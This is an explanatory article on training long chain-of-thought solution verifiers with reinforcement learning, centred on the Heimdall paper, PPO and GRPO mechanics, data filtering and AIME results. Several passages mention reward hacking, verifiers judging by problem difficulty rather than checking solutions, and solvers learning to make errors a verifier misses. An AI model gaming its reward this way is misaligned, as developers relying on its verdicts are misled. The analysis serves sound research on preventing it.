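# Training a long chain-of-thought model as a solution verifier with reinforcement learning

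## What a solution verifier is and how its verdicts are scored

A solution verifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution is correct. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from everything before it. The model that wrote the solution is called the solver. The verifier ends with a verdict, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Much of the research on verifiers uses mathematics, where experts can mostly agree on whether a solution is right.

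*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the task with a school-level problem. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month and takes streaming services instead. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, but Tim gets 20% off for bundling them. How much does he save? The proposed solution prices the bundle at 80% of 10 dollars, or 8 dollars, adds Netflix to get 18, and concludes that Tim saves 42 dollars. The arithmetic is correct, but the solver has overlooked the word "each". The two services cost 20 dollars before the discount and 16 after it, so Tim pays 26 and saves 34. The solution is therefore wrong, and the right verdict is 0. A verifier that only outputs scores gave it a 0.999 probability of being correct. A verifier that first wrote out a check of each step rejected it and identified the bundle price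 as the error.

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, set up the task in a very simple form. They give the model a problem and a solution, and prompt it to think step by step and end with a line that gives 1 or 0. Before that line, their verifier, also named Heimdall, writes a long chain of thought that runs to thousands of words and includes checks and second attempts.

Shi and Jin, who work at ByteDance, trained Heimdall with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Heimdall uses an algorithm called PPO, which is related to another called GRPO. The reward is +1 when Heimdall's verdict matches the solution's label and −1 when it doesn't. The reasoning before the verdict isn't scored separately, so training reinforces whatever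 reasoning tends to lead to the correct verdict.

### Three meanings of "correct"

Calling a solution correct can mean that its final answer is right, that every step is valid, or that its final answer matches a reference answer. People often confuse these, and a verifier can be good at checking one and poor at checking another.

A short program can match answers by comparing two numbers or two formulas, without any understanding of the problem. But it needs a reference answer in a form it can compare, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) observes that this has kept most research on such rewards within narrow tasks like math word problems, code and logic puzzles. Shi and Jin used a program of this kind to label their training data. Heimdall's task is much harder because it has to judge whether the final answer is right from the problem and the solution, without the reference answer.

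A solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps, because two mistakes can cancel out or a guess can be correct. *ProcessBench* (2024) is a test set of model-written solutions in which people marked the errors. Among its solutions with a correct final answer, 32.2% contained a faulty step on problems from OlympiadBench and 51.8% on problems from Omni-MATH, both collections of hard competition problems. The models that wrote these solutions date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models will have different rates.

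Checking the final answer is pointless for proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion. In one of Shi and Jin's examples, from the 2025 Canadian Mathematical Olympiad, players standing in a circle repeatedly update their votes for team captain, and the task is to prove that after enough rounds they all vote for the same person. The solver's proof reached that conclusion, but its fourth step relied on a wrong description of how the votes change. Shi and Jin had changed the prompt to ask about each proof step, and Heimdall gave the verdict 0 because of that step.

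The requirement that every step be valid can be applied more or less strictly. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as correct only if the solver has also justified it, and marks down everything that follows from an earlier mistake. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates fatal errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. A proof with a small slip can therefore fail under one standard and pass under the other. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) checks the final answer separately from whether the reasoning justifies it. Together, the two checks agreed with a strong prompted judge (a general-purpose model asked to judge, with no training for that task) significantly better than either check alone.

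### What verifiers are for

The oldest use of a verifier is filtering a solver's attempts. A solver that gets a hard problem right one time in ten has about a 96% chance of getting it right at least once in thirty attempts, but that's only useful if something can pick out the correct one. The usual method, best-of-N, has a verifier score N attempts and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Verifiers can also supply rewards for training solvers. When a problem has a reference answer, a program can check the solver's answer against it, but proofs have no such answer and need a verifier that can judge the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained only on final answers still often write invalid proofs and, when judging proofs, often accept ones with obvious logical flaws. A better verifier could reward the solver for valid proofs, though the solver could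 also learn to make errors that the verifier misses.

Some problems also have no known answer, or have solutions that few people can check. Shao and colleagues note that human readers can find the holes in a proof without a reference solution, and they want a model that does the same. Human checking is slow and expensive. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of expert labour to grade 200 solutions. Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs mechanically, but only if they are written in a formal language, and most solutions are in ordinary prose.

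### Verifiers from 2021 to 2024

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained verifiers that output only a score. They had a solver write 100 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school problems, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems they again sampled 100 solutions and kept the one with the highest score. This helped about as much as making the solver 30 times larger. Accuracy rose with more samples up to about 400 and then fell, apparently because a large enough sample includes wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. A small verifier worked well with a large solver, so they suspected that it relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than thorough checking.

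Labels based on final answers also teach a verifier to approve bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) instead paid people to label individual steps, collecting 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They prioritized solutions with wrong final answers that their best verifier so far rated highly, because these were the most useful for training. The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the product of those probabilities is the solution's score. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of about 0.60, so a long solution needs a very high probability at each step to score well. On recent high-school science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts per question to choose from, the step-trained verifier picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers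 and 61.3% for a simple majority vote. The two verifiers had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that held the data fixed.

Having people label each step of a solution is expensive. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), the main alternative is to have a model continue from a given step many times and check whether the attempts reach the right answer. Pandit and colleagues object that this measures whether a step could lead to a right answer, not whether the step is true.

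Zhang and colleagues had the verifier write out its reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks. The solution to the problem about Tim's streaming bill scored 0.0015. The verifier was less decisive about a solution to a harder algebra problem with an error in one line, which scored 0.438. Using these scores to choose among a solver's attempts raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. The trained verifier also beat a prompted judge, though both models are now very old.

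The researchers trained their verifier to imitate written checks. Another model wrote these checks with access to a correct solution, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right verdict. Shi and Jin object to imitation because good checks are hard to get if the model writing them is bad at checking. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a correct or incorrect label for each solution, and the model learns its own way of checking.

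### Scoring the verdicts

A verifier can err by accepting a wrong solution (a false positive) or rejecting a correct one (a false negative). The true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, so it matters most to anyone relying on an accepted solution.

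A verifier's precision depends on the solutions it is given. For example, a verifier with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.90 might be given two batches of 2,000 solutions.

| | Half the solutions are right | 5% of the solutions are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 1,000 | 100 |
| Right solutions accepted | 950 | 95 |
| Wrong solutions | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 100 | 190 |
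| Accuracy | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Precision | 90.5% | 33.3% |

Accuracy barely moves, while precision collapses. In the second batch two out of three accepted solutions are wrong, simply because there are so many wrong ones to let through. Worse, a useless verifier that always outputs 0 would have 95% accuracy on that batch and beat the working one. If p is the share of solutions that are right, then

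precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)).

The formula also implies that on hard problems, where few solutions are correct, a developer can raise precision far more by getting the verifier to reject more wrong solutions than by getting it to accept more correct ones. When 5% of solutions are correct, a perfect TPR would raise precision only from 33% to 34%, while raising TNR from 0.90 to 0.99 would raise it to 83%.

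*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as the verifier's precision minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution, the accuracy of the accepted solutions approaches the verifier's precision, so the difference is the improvement due to the verifier. The verifier in the table adds about 40 percentage points in the first batch and 28 in the second. With a solver that is already right 95% of the time, it would add between four and five. Lu and colleagues tested 144 solver-verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and found that verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well.

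A verifier's TPR and TNR vary with the solver and the problems, though the arithmetic above treats them as fixed. A figure for either rate therefore means little without knowing which solver and problems it came from. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak solver but only 17% of those from a strong one. Strong solvers tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the result looks sound, while weak solvers contradict themselves. TPR also fell as problems got harder.

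To compare verifiers across test sets with different mixes of correct and incorrect solutions, researchers often combine TPR and TNR. Balanced accuracy is their average. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR), which drops sharply if either one is low. It differs from the ordinary F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In Pandit and colleagues' test of step-by-step checking, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56% but a balanced F1 of only 25%. These scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 14% of the wrong ones. The weaker models in that test generally failed in this way, by approving nearly every step.

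Measures of this kind do not assess the reasons for a verdict. Kong and colleagues found that verifiers quite often reject a bad proof but misidentify what is wrong with it.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

Much of the hope for verifiers rests on the idea that checking is easier than solving, which Cobbe and colleagues simply assumed. Solving a problem requires finding a chain of valid steps from the givens to the conclusion, among a vast number of chains that lead nowhere, while checking a solution only requires following a chain that already exists. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares this to a map, where the solver has to find a route and the verifier only has to confirm that each stretch of road is there. Filling in a Sudoku grid, for example, can take a long search, but checking a finished one takes a minute. *Rubric Curriculum RL*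 (2026) adds that any checker can also be used to solve problems, by proposing candidates and testing them until one passes. The two tasks therefore differ in how much search they require. Whether a clever method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, which is still open.

Whether language models find it easier to check an answer than to produce one depends on the task. Across nine benchmarks, Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, and less with knowledge questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them. Checking a prose proof, unlike checking a Sudoku grid, also involves some solving, because the author skips steps that a careful reader has to fill in.

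Pandit and colleagues offer more direct evidence. They had three frontier models from 2025 check their own olympiad solutions, and on most problems the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. This is a low bar, because the two shares would be equal for a verifier that approved every step without reading it.

A verifier may check a solution just by solving the problem again and comparing answers, in which case checking is no easier than solving. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this. Their verifiers tended to write their own reference solution, and on hard problems 39.1% of the false negatives contained a mistake in that reference. In those cases, the verifier got the problem wrong and then rejected a correct solution for disagreeing with it. The figure doesn't measure how often verifiers re-solve a problem correctly, because those cases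 contain no such mistake. Zhang and colleagues' verifier did something similar on a small scale with Tim's bill, when it worked out its own price for the bundle and compared. Some developers try to forbid re-solving. A prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the model to inspect the given steps and not to re-solve the problem, except for a single local derivation where one is needed.

A verifier that re-solves the problem will accept a wrong solution if it makes the same mistake as the solver, because their answers will agree. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers accept more wrong solutions the more closely the solver's writing resembles their own. Shi and Jin call verification "a special type of problem solving", but they found that the problems Heimdall had trouble verifying were not always the ones that were hard to solve. If Heimdall only re-solved problems, difficulty in verifying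 should match difficulty in solving more closely.

A verifier can earn a reward for the right verdict on a final answer either by checking the solution carefully or by solving the problem again, so the reward can't show which it did. Proofs are a better test because they have no final answer to compare.

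## Heimdall: training a verifier with PPO

Every problem that Shi and Jin used to train Heimdall has a known final answer, so a program could label the solutions as correct or incorrect. The problems come from official competition websites and from Art of Problem Solving, an American site for competition mathematics. Shi and Jin say their collection is similar to that of *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University had published a month earlier. The *DAPO* team had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number, because programs misread whole numbers less often than formulas. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new problem asked for a + b + c. Shi and Jin don't say whether they did the same. This matters because a misread answer would give a solution the wrong label, and training would then reward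 the wrong verdict.

The solver was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. It wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the program labelled each solution 1 or 0.

A model of this kind first reasons at length, with false starts, and then writes a short solution. Shi and Jin deleted the reasoning, which made the prompts shorter and cleaner. But some of the remaining solutions give only the answer in a single sentence. These leave the verifier no steps to check, so it largely has to solve the problem itself. Shi and Jin suggest that having another model write fuller summaries would make verification easier.

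The verifier is prompted to judge only whether the final answer is correct. A right verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so the average reward is twice the accuracy, minus one. A verifier that flips a coin earns 0 on average, and one that is right 94.5% of the time earns 0.89. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes nearly the same set-up, with a problem, a model's solution, a label and a program that compares the verdict with the label.

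### PPO step by step

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. When PPO trains a language model, each action is writing one token (a word or piece of a word). Training repeats a cycle of four steps.

**Sampling.** The current verifier writes responses to a batch of prompts, and a program assigns each response a reward. A response may contain thousands of tokens but receives only one reward, at the end, so the algorithm has to determine which tokens contributed to it.

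**Estimating the expected reward.** A second network, the value model (or critic), reads the response up to some point and predicts the reward it will earn. Suppose the verifier is checking the wrong solution to the problem about Tim's streaming bill and reaches the right verdict on 70% of its attempts. The expected reward at the start is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. On one attempt, the verifier writes that the two services cost 10 dollars *each*. From there it would be right 95% of the time, so the expected reward rises to 0.9.

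**Computing the advantage.** The advantage measures how much better the outcome was than the value model predicted. In the simplest version, it is the final reward minus the prediction at that token. If the attempt ends with the right verdict, the tokens at the start have an advantage of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, while those after the discovery have an advantage of only 0.1, because the prediction had risen to 0.9 by then. If another attempt ends with the wrong verdict, its first tokens have an advantage of −1 − 0.4 = −1.4.

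Most versions of PPO use a more general formula. Let V(t) be the prediction just before token t, and let r(t) be the reward for that token, which is zero for all but the last. The surprise at token t is

δ(t) = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t),

and the advantage is

A(t) = δ(t) + λδ(t+1) + λ²δ(t+2) + …

In the example, δ is 0.5 at the token where the verifier notices "each". The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much credit earlier tokens get for this. They get none at λ = 0 and all of it at λ = 1, where the sum reduces to the final reward minus V(t). A lower λ makes the advantages less noisy but more dependent on the value model being right.

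**Updating the model.** The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. It reuses each batch for several updates to save computation. The batch came from the old version of the model, though, and becomes a worse guide as the model changes. PPO therefore removes the incentive to move far from the old version. For each token, let ρ be its new probability divided by its old one. The algorithm maximizes the average over all tokens of

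min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. The table shows what happens to a token whose old probability was 0.50.

| Advantage A | New probability | ρ | ρA | Clipped ρ × A | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| +0.6 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
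| +0.6 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −1.4 | 0.40 | 0.8 | −1.12 | −1.12 | −1.12 |
| −1.4 | 0.30 | 0.6 | −0.84 | −1.12 | −1.12 |
| −1.4 | 0.75 | 1.5 | −2.10 | −1.68 | −2.10 |

Raising a good token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 improves the objective, but raising it further to 0.75 adds nothing. Lowering a bad token's probability below 0.40 also adds nothing. The last row shows why the formula takes the minimum. If an update meant for other tokens has made a bad token more likely, the full penalty still applies, so training pushes that token's probability back down.

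Schulman and colleagues compared runs on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit.

Because the limit is on a ratio, it mostly restrains rare tokens. In *DAPO*'s example, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive to increase it disappears, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Similarly, if a verifier only occasionally starts a second check, each batch could make that habit only slightly more common, however well it works. For this reason, *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

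During the same cycle, the algorithm also trains the value model to bring its predictions closer to the rewards that the responses actually earned.

### How GRPO does without a value model

The value model is usually about as large as the model in training, so it takes up a lot of memory. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one earns a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to avoid both problems. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the average reward of the group replaces the prediction. The advantage of a response is

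A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a verifier judges the same solution eight times and is right six times. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right verdict has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *SPPO* that with right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage depends only on p, the share of the group that is right. It is √((1 − p)/p) for a right verdict and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. If only one verdict in eight had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to rare successes and rare failures, and gets no learning signal when all eight verdicts agree.

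GRPO also needs several responses to every prompt, and it gives every token in a response the same advantage. So the sentence in which the verifier points out "each" gets no more credit than the filler around it. PPO can in principle give them different credit, which is the main argument for keeping a value model.

### What "vanilla PPO" leaves open

Shi and Jin write only that they ran "the vanilla PPO algorithm on a reasoning model", without naming the model. When they describe how they collected solutions, they call DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B "the policy model". That term usually means the model being trained, so my guess is that it may have been Heimdall's starting point as well as its solver. They also leave out λ, ε, the learning rate, the batch size, the maximum response length, the starting point of the value model, and the number of problems before and after filtering. Shi and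 Jin's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, doesn't link to a model or dataset for the paper.

These omissions matter because PPO can fail badly on long reasoning. A month before Heimdall, Yuan, Yue and colleagues, also at ByteDance, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems with the same reward of +1 or −1 (*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, 2025). With common PPO settings, the model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced the failure to two faults in the value model.

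One problem was the value model's starting point. Developers often start with a copy of a reward model, a network trained to score finished responses. It gives unfinished text a low score, and the earlier the text breaks off, the lower the score. The value model's predictions therefore rise as a response goes on, whatever the response says, and each rise is treated as a better result than expected. The earliest tokens have the most rises ahead of them, so they get the largest advantages. Training then favours early tokens, and the model learns to write less.

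The other fault was the usual choice of λ = 0.95, which shrinks the final reward's weight by 5% with every token further from the end. The weight falls to 0.6% a hundred tokens back and to practically zero a thousand tokens back, so the value model learns almost nothing about the early part of a long response.

Yuan and colleagues trained the value model on its own before the main run, then used λ = 1 for it and a lower λ for the policy. Ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Training the value model first raised this to 29.4%, and using the two λ values as well raised it to 41.9%. GRPO solved 35.8%. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) later adjusted λ to the length of each response.

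Yet PPO doesn't always need such repairs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used λ = 1 throughout and randomly initialized the value model's output layer. Their models, with up to 32 billion parameters, improved steadily and wrote longer responses. Wang and colleagues also used λ = 1, but PPO lowered their 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score across five mathematics tests from 45.0 to 44.1, though it raised their 7-billion-parameter model's average from 52.5 to 56.4. So "vanilla PPO" can describe a run that collapses, stalls or works. Heimdall's responses grew longer during training, so Shi and Jin evidently avoided the collapse, but other researchers can't tell from the paper how to do the same.

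A run that doesn't collapse may still distribute credit poorly. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, stopped a solver partway through its responses and had it continue many times from each stopping point, to measure its real chance of success there. That chance often jumped or fell sharply from one point to the next, while the value model's predictions stayed nearly flat. They blame this partly on the training target. With λ = 1, every token in a response has the same target, the final reward R. If the predictions for a response are v(t) and their average is v̄, then

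average of (v(t) − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v(t) − v̄)².

The last term is smallest when all the predictions in a response are equal, so each response on its own pushes the value model towards predicting the same value throughout. Enough varied data would in principle correct this, because responses pass through different points and end differently, but in practice neighbouring tokens produce nearly identical updates. Li and colleagues got better predictions by training the value model on only three widely spaced tokens per response. This reduced the error by 36% at a point 30% of the way through a response, and by 11% and 21% at later points.

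These experiments were on solvers. If the same thing happens in a verifier, the value model will miss the jump from 0.4 to 0.9 when the verifier finds the error in Tim's bill. Every token will then get about the same advantage, so PPO becomes much like GRPO.

### Why the filter removes one-sided problems

Shi and Jin found that the choice of problems was critical. They removed every problem that the solver got right in all of its attempts or in none. Otherwise, they argue, the verifier may learn to judge how hard the problem is instead of whether the solution is correct.

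Suppose the solver always gets 40% of the problems right, always gets 30% wrong, and produces an even mix of right and wrong solutions on the remaining 30%. A verifier that can only distinguish easy problems from hard ones accepts every solution in the first group and rejects every solution in the second. It is right on all of those and on half of the rest, so it reaches 85% accuracy and an average reward of 0.70 without checking any solutions. After filtering, only the mixed problems remain. The same verifier is now right 50% of the time and its average reward is zero, so it has to check the solutions to do better.

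The filter keeps problems whose solutions are almost all right. If 15 of a problem's 16 solutions are right, a verifier that always answers "correct" on that problem is still right 94% of the time. A solver that succeeds on 95% of its attempts at a problem will get all 16 right only 44% of the time, so more than half of such problems stay in the data. Shi and Jin could have avoided this by keeping equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, but they don't mention doing so. It would also have wasted data, since a problem with 15 right solutions would contribute only two examples.

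An overall imbalance between labels has caused related problems in training other verifiers. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better, when one label was much more common than the other. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved it. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a solver and a verifier together. The solver is mostly wrong at first, so the verifier drifted towards rejecting everything. *RL Tango* addressed this by weighting each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of its label's frequency. With 900 wrong solutions and 100 right ones, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

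However, having equal numbers of right and wrong solutions doesn't prevent a verifier from judging by difficulty. If half the data were right solutions to easy problems and half were wrong solutions to hard ones, the labels would balance, but a verifier could score 100% from the difficulty of the problems alone, without reading any solutions. Heimdall's filter deals with this shortcut but doesn't guarantee balanced labels, so it would make sense to both filter the data and balance the labels.

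*DAPO* uses a similar filter for a different purpose. It drops prompts that the model in training always gets right or always gets wrong, because the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Heimdall's filter depends on the solver's record instead. If the solver gets a problem right 16 times out of 16 but the verifier's verdicts on those solutions are split, the verifier could still learn a lot from them under GRPO. However, it might partly learn to accept any solution to an easy problem.

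### The training curves

During training, Shi and Jin measured Heimdall's accuracy in judging solutions to the 30 AIME problems of 2024. It rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, equivalent to a rise in average reward from 0.25 to 0.89. Within 20 training steps, Heimdall was more accurate than o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model prompted to judge solutions. Shi and Jin also used these problems to choose which version of the model to keep, so 94.5% probably slightly overstates its accuracy. They tested the chosen version separately on the 2025 problems.

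Accuracy climbed quickly at first while response length went up and down. Later the responses grew steadily longer and accuracy levelled off. Shi and Jin argue that small changes were enough for the early gains, and that the hardest remaining cases needed more and more reasoning. They conclude that accuracy "scales" with response length, but the curves don't show that the extra length caused the improvement. Both rose as training went on, and the fastest gains came before the responses had grown much. Capping the length of the finished model's responses would have tested this more directly.

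A second run, which used all the problems without filtering, fell behind the filtered run, and the gap widened as training continued. This supports filtering, but not necessarily Shi and Jin's reason for it. The unfiltered model may have learned to judge by difficulty, or it may have used many of its training steps on problems it could learn little from. One could test which by taking problems with both right and wrong solutions and measuring how often each model gives all the solutions to a problem the same verdict. Later work on ProofVerifier found that rewards based only on right-or-wrong verdicts can make training unstable.

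### Forward and backward checking

Shi and Jin read some of Heimdall's responses and found two kinds of checking. In forward checking, the verifier checks in order whether each step of the solution follows from what came before. In backward checking, it tests whether a conclusion fits the known conditions, for example by putting a claimed root back into the equation. Backward checking is often quicker, but it works only when there is something to test the conclusion against, and it can confirm a final answer without showing that the steps were valid.

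Their example is a problem from AIME 2025 about a sequence of fractions that starts at x₁ = 25/11 and continues by the rule

xₖ₊₁ = ⅓ (xₖ + 1/xₖ − 1).

The task is to write x₂₀₂₅ as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and find the last three digits of m + n. Nobody could write out the fraction itself, because the numbers roughly double in length at every step. By Heimdall's account, the solution begins by writing each term as a fraction aₖ/bₖ in lowest terms, and then gives separate rules for the top and the bottom:

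aₖ₊₁ = aₖ² + bₖ² − aₖbₖ and bₖ₊₁ = 3aₖbₖ.

Heimdall first checks this forwards by substituting aₖ/bₖ into the original rule. It finds that xₖ + 1/xₖ equals (aₖ² + bₖ²)/(aₖbₖ) and concludes that the step "seems correct". Later it checks backwards with numbers. From 25 and 11, the rules give 471 and 825 for the second term, which Heimdall uses to work out the third. It ends with the correct verdict, 1.

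That first step wrongly states that the rules keep the fractions in lowest terms, since 471 and 825 are both divisible by 3. This matters because the problem asks for m + n in lowest terms. Under these rules, the sum of the numerator and denominator starts at 36 and is squared at every step, so it always ends in 6, but the correct answer is 248. The solution must have cancelled the extra threes at some point to get 248. Heimdall's reward depended only on whether 248 was right, and in the excerpts that Shi and Jin print, it accepts the step without mentioning the common factor. Its output does mention "some initial confusion" in the solver's explanation, which may refer to this flaw.

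## Heimdall's verdicts: accuracy, comparison with o1-mini and missed errors

Shi and Jin measured Heimdall's accuracy on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can label solutions as correct or incorrect almost without error. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the solver from the training phase, wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and Heimdall judged each solution 64 times. This produced 1,920 solutions and 122,880 verdicts for each year.

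Shi and Jin also used the 64 verdicts on each solution to measure how much voting helps. To estimate the accuracy of a vote among eight verdicts, for example, they drew eight at random and took the majority. They repeated such draws 2,048 times.

A single Heimdall verdict was right 94.5% of the time on AIME 2024. With more votes, accuracy levelled off at about 97.5% on AIME 2024 and 96.0% on AIME 2025. The prompted judge, o1-mini, scored 80.9% and 75.3%. The table compares these results with the score of a judge that accepts every solution, which equals the solver's pass rate.

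| Solver and problems | Judge | Accuracy | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | Heimdall before training | 62.5% | about 72% |
| | o1-mini | 80.9% | about 72% |
| | Heimdall, single verdict | 94.5% | about 72% |
| | Heimdall, majority vote | 97.5% | about 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | o1-mini | 75.3% | 54–60% |
| | Heimdall, majority vote | 96.0% | 54–60% |
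| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | Heimdall | 90.1% | 70–75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME 2025 | Heimdall | 89.9% | about 87% |

These figures are less precise than one would expect from the number of verdicts. Repeated draws remove the noise from the choice of verdicts, but there are only 30 problems a year, and solutions to the same problem tend to share mistakes. Each problem supplies 3.3% of a year's solutions, so the 48 misjudged solutions behind an accuracy of 97.5% could all belong to one problem. The gap between Heimdall's two voted scores is 29 solutions, less than half of one problem's share, so it is weak evidence of which year was harder.

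AIME 2025 is the fairer test, since Shi and Jin chose the final version of Heimdall by its score on AIME 2024. The older problems had also been online for a year. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) compared models' scores on the two exams with those of human contestants and found that many models did 10 to 20 points better on AIME 2024 than the human results would predict. They attribute this to models having seen the problems in training. A verifier that remembers an answer can give the right verdict without checking the solution. Shi and Jin collected their training problems from competition sites and don't mention removing AIME problems. AIME 2025 isn't perfectly clean either, because Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of its problems online, mostly the easier ones.

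### The low starting point

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which introduced the solver, reports that it solves 72.6% of AIME 2024 problems. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured 71.8% over 64 attempts per problem. A judge that accepts every solution is right as often as the solver is, so Heimdall, which started training at 62.5% accuracy, was initially about ten points worse than such a judge.

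To score that badly, Heimdall must have failed to accept at least about one in seven correct solutions. Only about 27% of the solutions were wrong, so even if it had accepted every wrong one, the rest of its errors must have been on correct ones. Shi and Jin don't explain how they scored responses that broke off before reaching a verdict, so some of these errors may have been such responses.

The first ten points that Heimdall gained in training therefore only brought it level with approving every solution. This may partly explain why accuracy climbed so fast at the start, because a model that rejects too many solutions can gain several points by becoming more lenient, without getting better at finding errors.

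The starting score also implies that Heimdall either began as a weaker model than the solver or initially made poor use of its ability to solve the problems. A judge can solve the problem itself and accept a solution only if the answers match. Its verdict is then right whenever its own answer is right, so its accuracy is at least as high as its own pass rate. A copy of the solver could have scored at least 72% this way.

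### How strong a rival o1-mini was

On AIME 2024, Heimdall's single verdicts were wrong 5.5% of the time and o1-mini's 19.1%. The larger gap on AIME 2025, almost 21 points, is an uneven comparison because Heimdall's 96.0% comes from voting, while o1-mini's 75.3% appears to be its accuracy without voting. If voting gained Heimdall about three points, as it did on AIME 2024, a single verdict would have been right about 93% of the time, still far more often than o1-mini's.

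o1-mini's score fell by 5.6 points from one year to the next. Shi and Jin take this as evidence that the 2025 solutions are harder to verify, but a change in the mix of right and wrong solutions could produce the same drop. The solver's pass rate on AIME 2025 was only 54.2% in Shi and Jin's test, 56.6% in that of Zhu and colleagues and 60.0% in that of Balunovic and colleagues, who made four attempts per problem. Suppose o1-mini accepted 89% of correct solutions and rejected 59% of wrong ones in both years. Its accuracy would then be

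- 0.726 × 0.89 + 0.274 × 0.59 = 81% on AIME 2024
- 0.542 × 0.89 + 0.458 × 0.59 = 75% on AIME 2025

These figures assume no difference in difficulty, yet they almost exactly match its real scores. A judge that is better at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones loses accuracy whenever the solver gets worse.

A bigger problem is that o1-mini was a weak baseline even in April 2025. It solved 63.6% of AIME 2024 according to *DeepSeek-R1*, so it was judging solutions from a better solver. OpenAI had released its successor, o3-mini, in January 2025. At its highest setting, o3-mini solved 86.7% of AIME 2025 in Balunovic and colleagues' test. By the argument above, o3-mini could have judged at least 86.7% of the solutions correctly by solving each problem and comparing answers. That would have cut Heimdall's lead from almost 21 points to nine or less.

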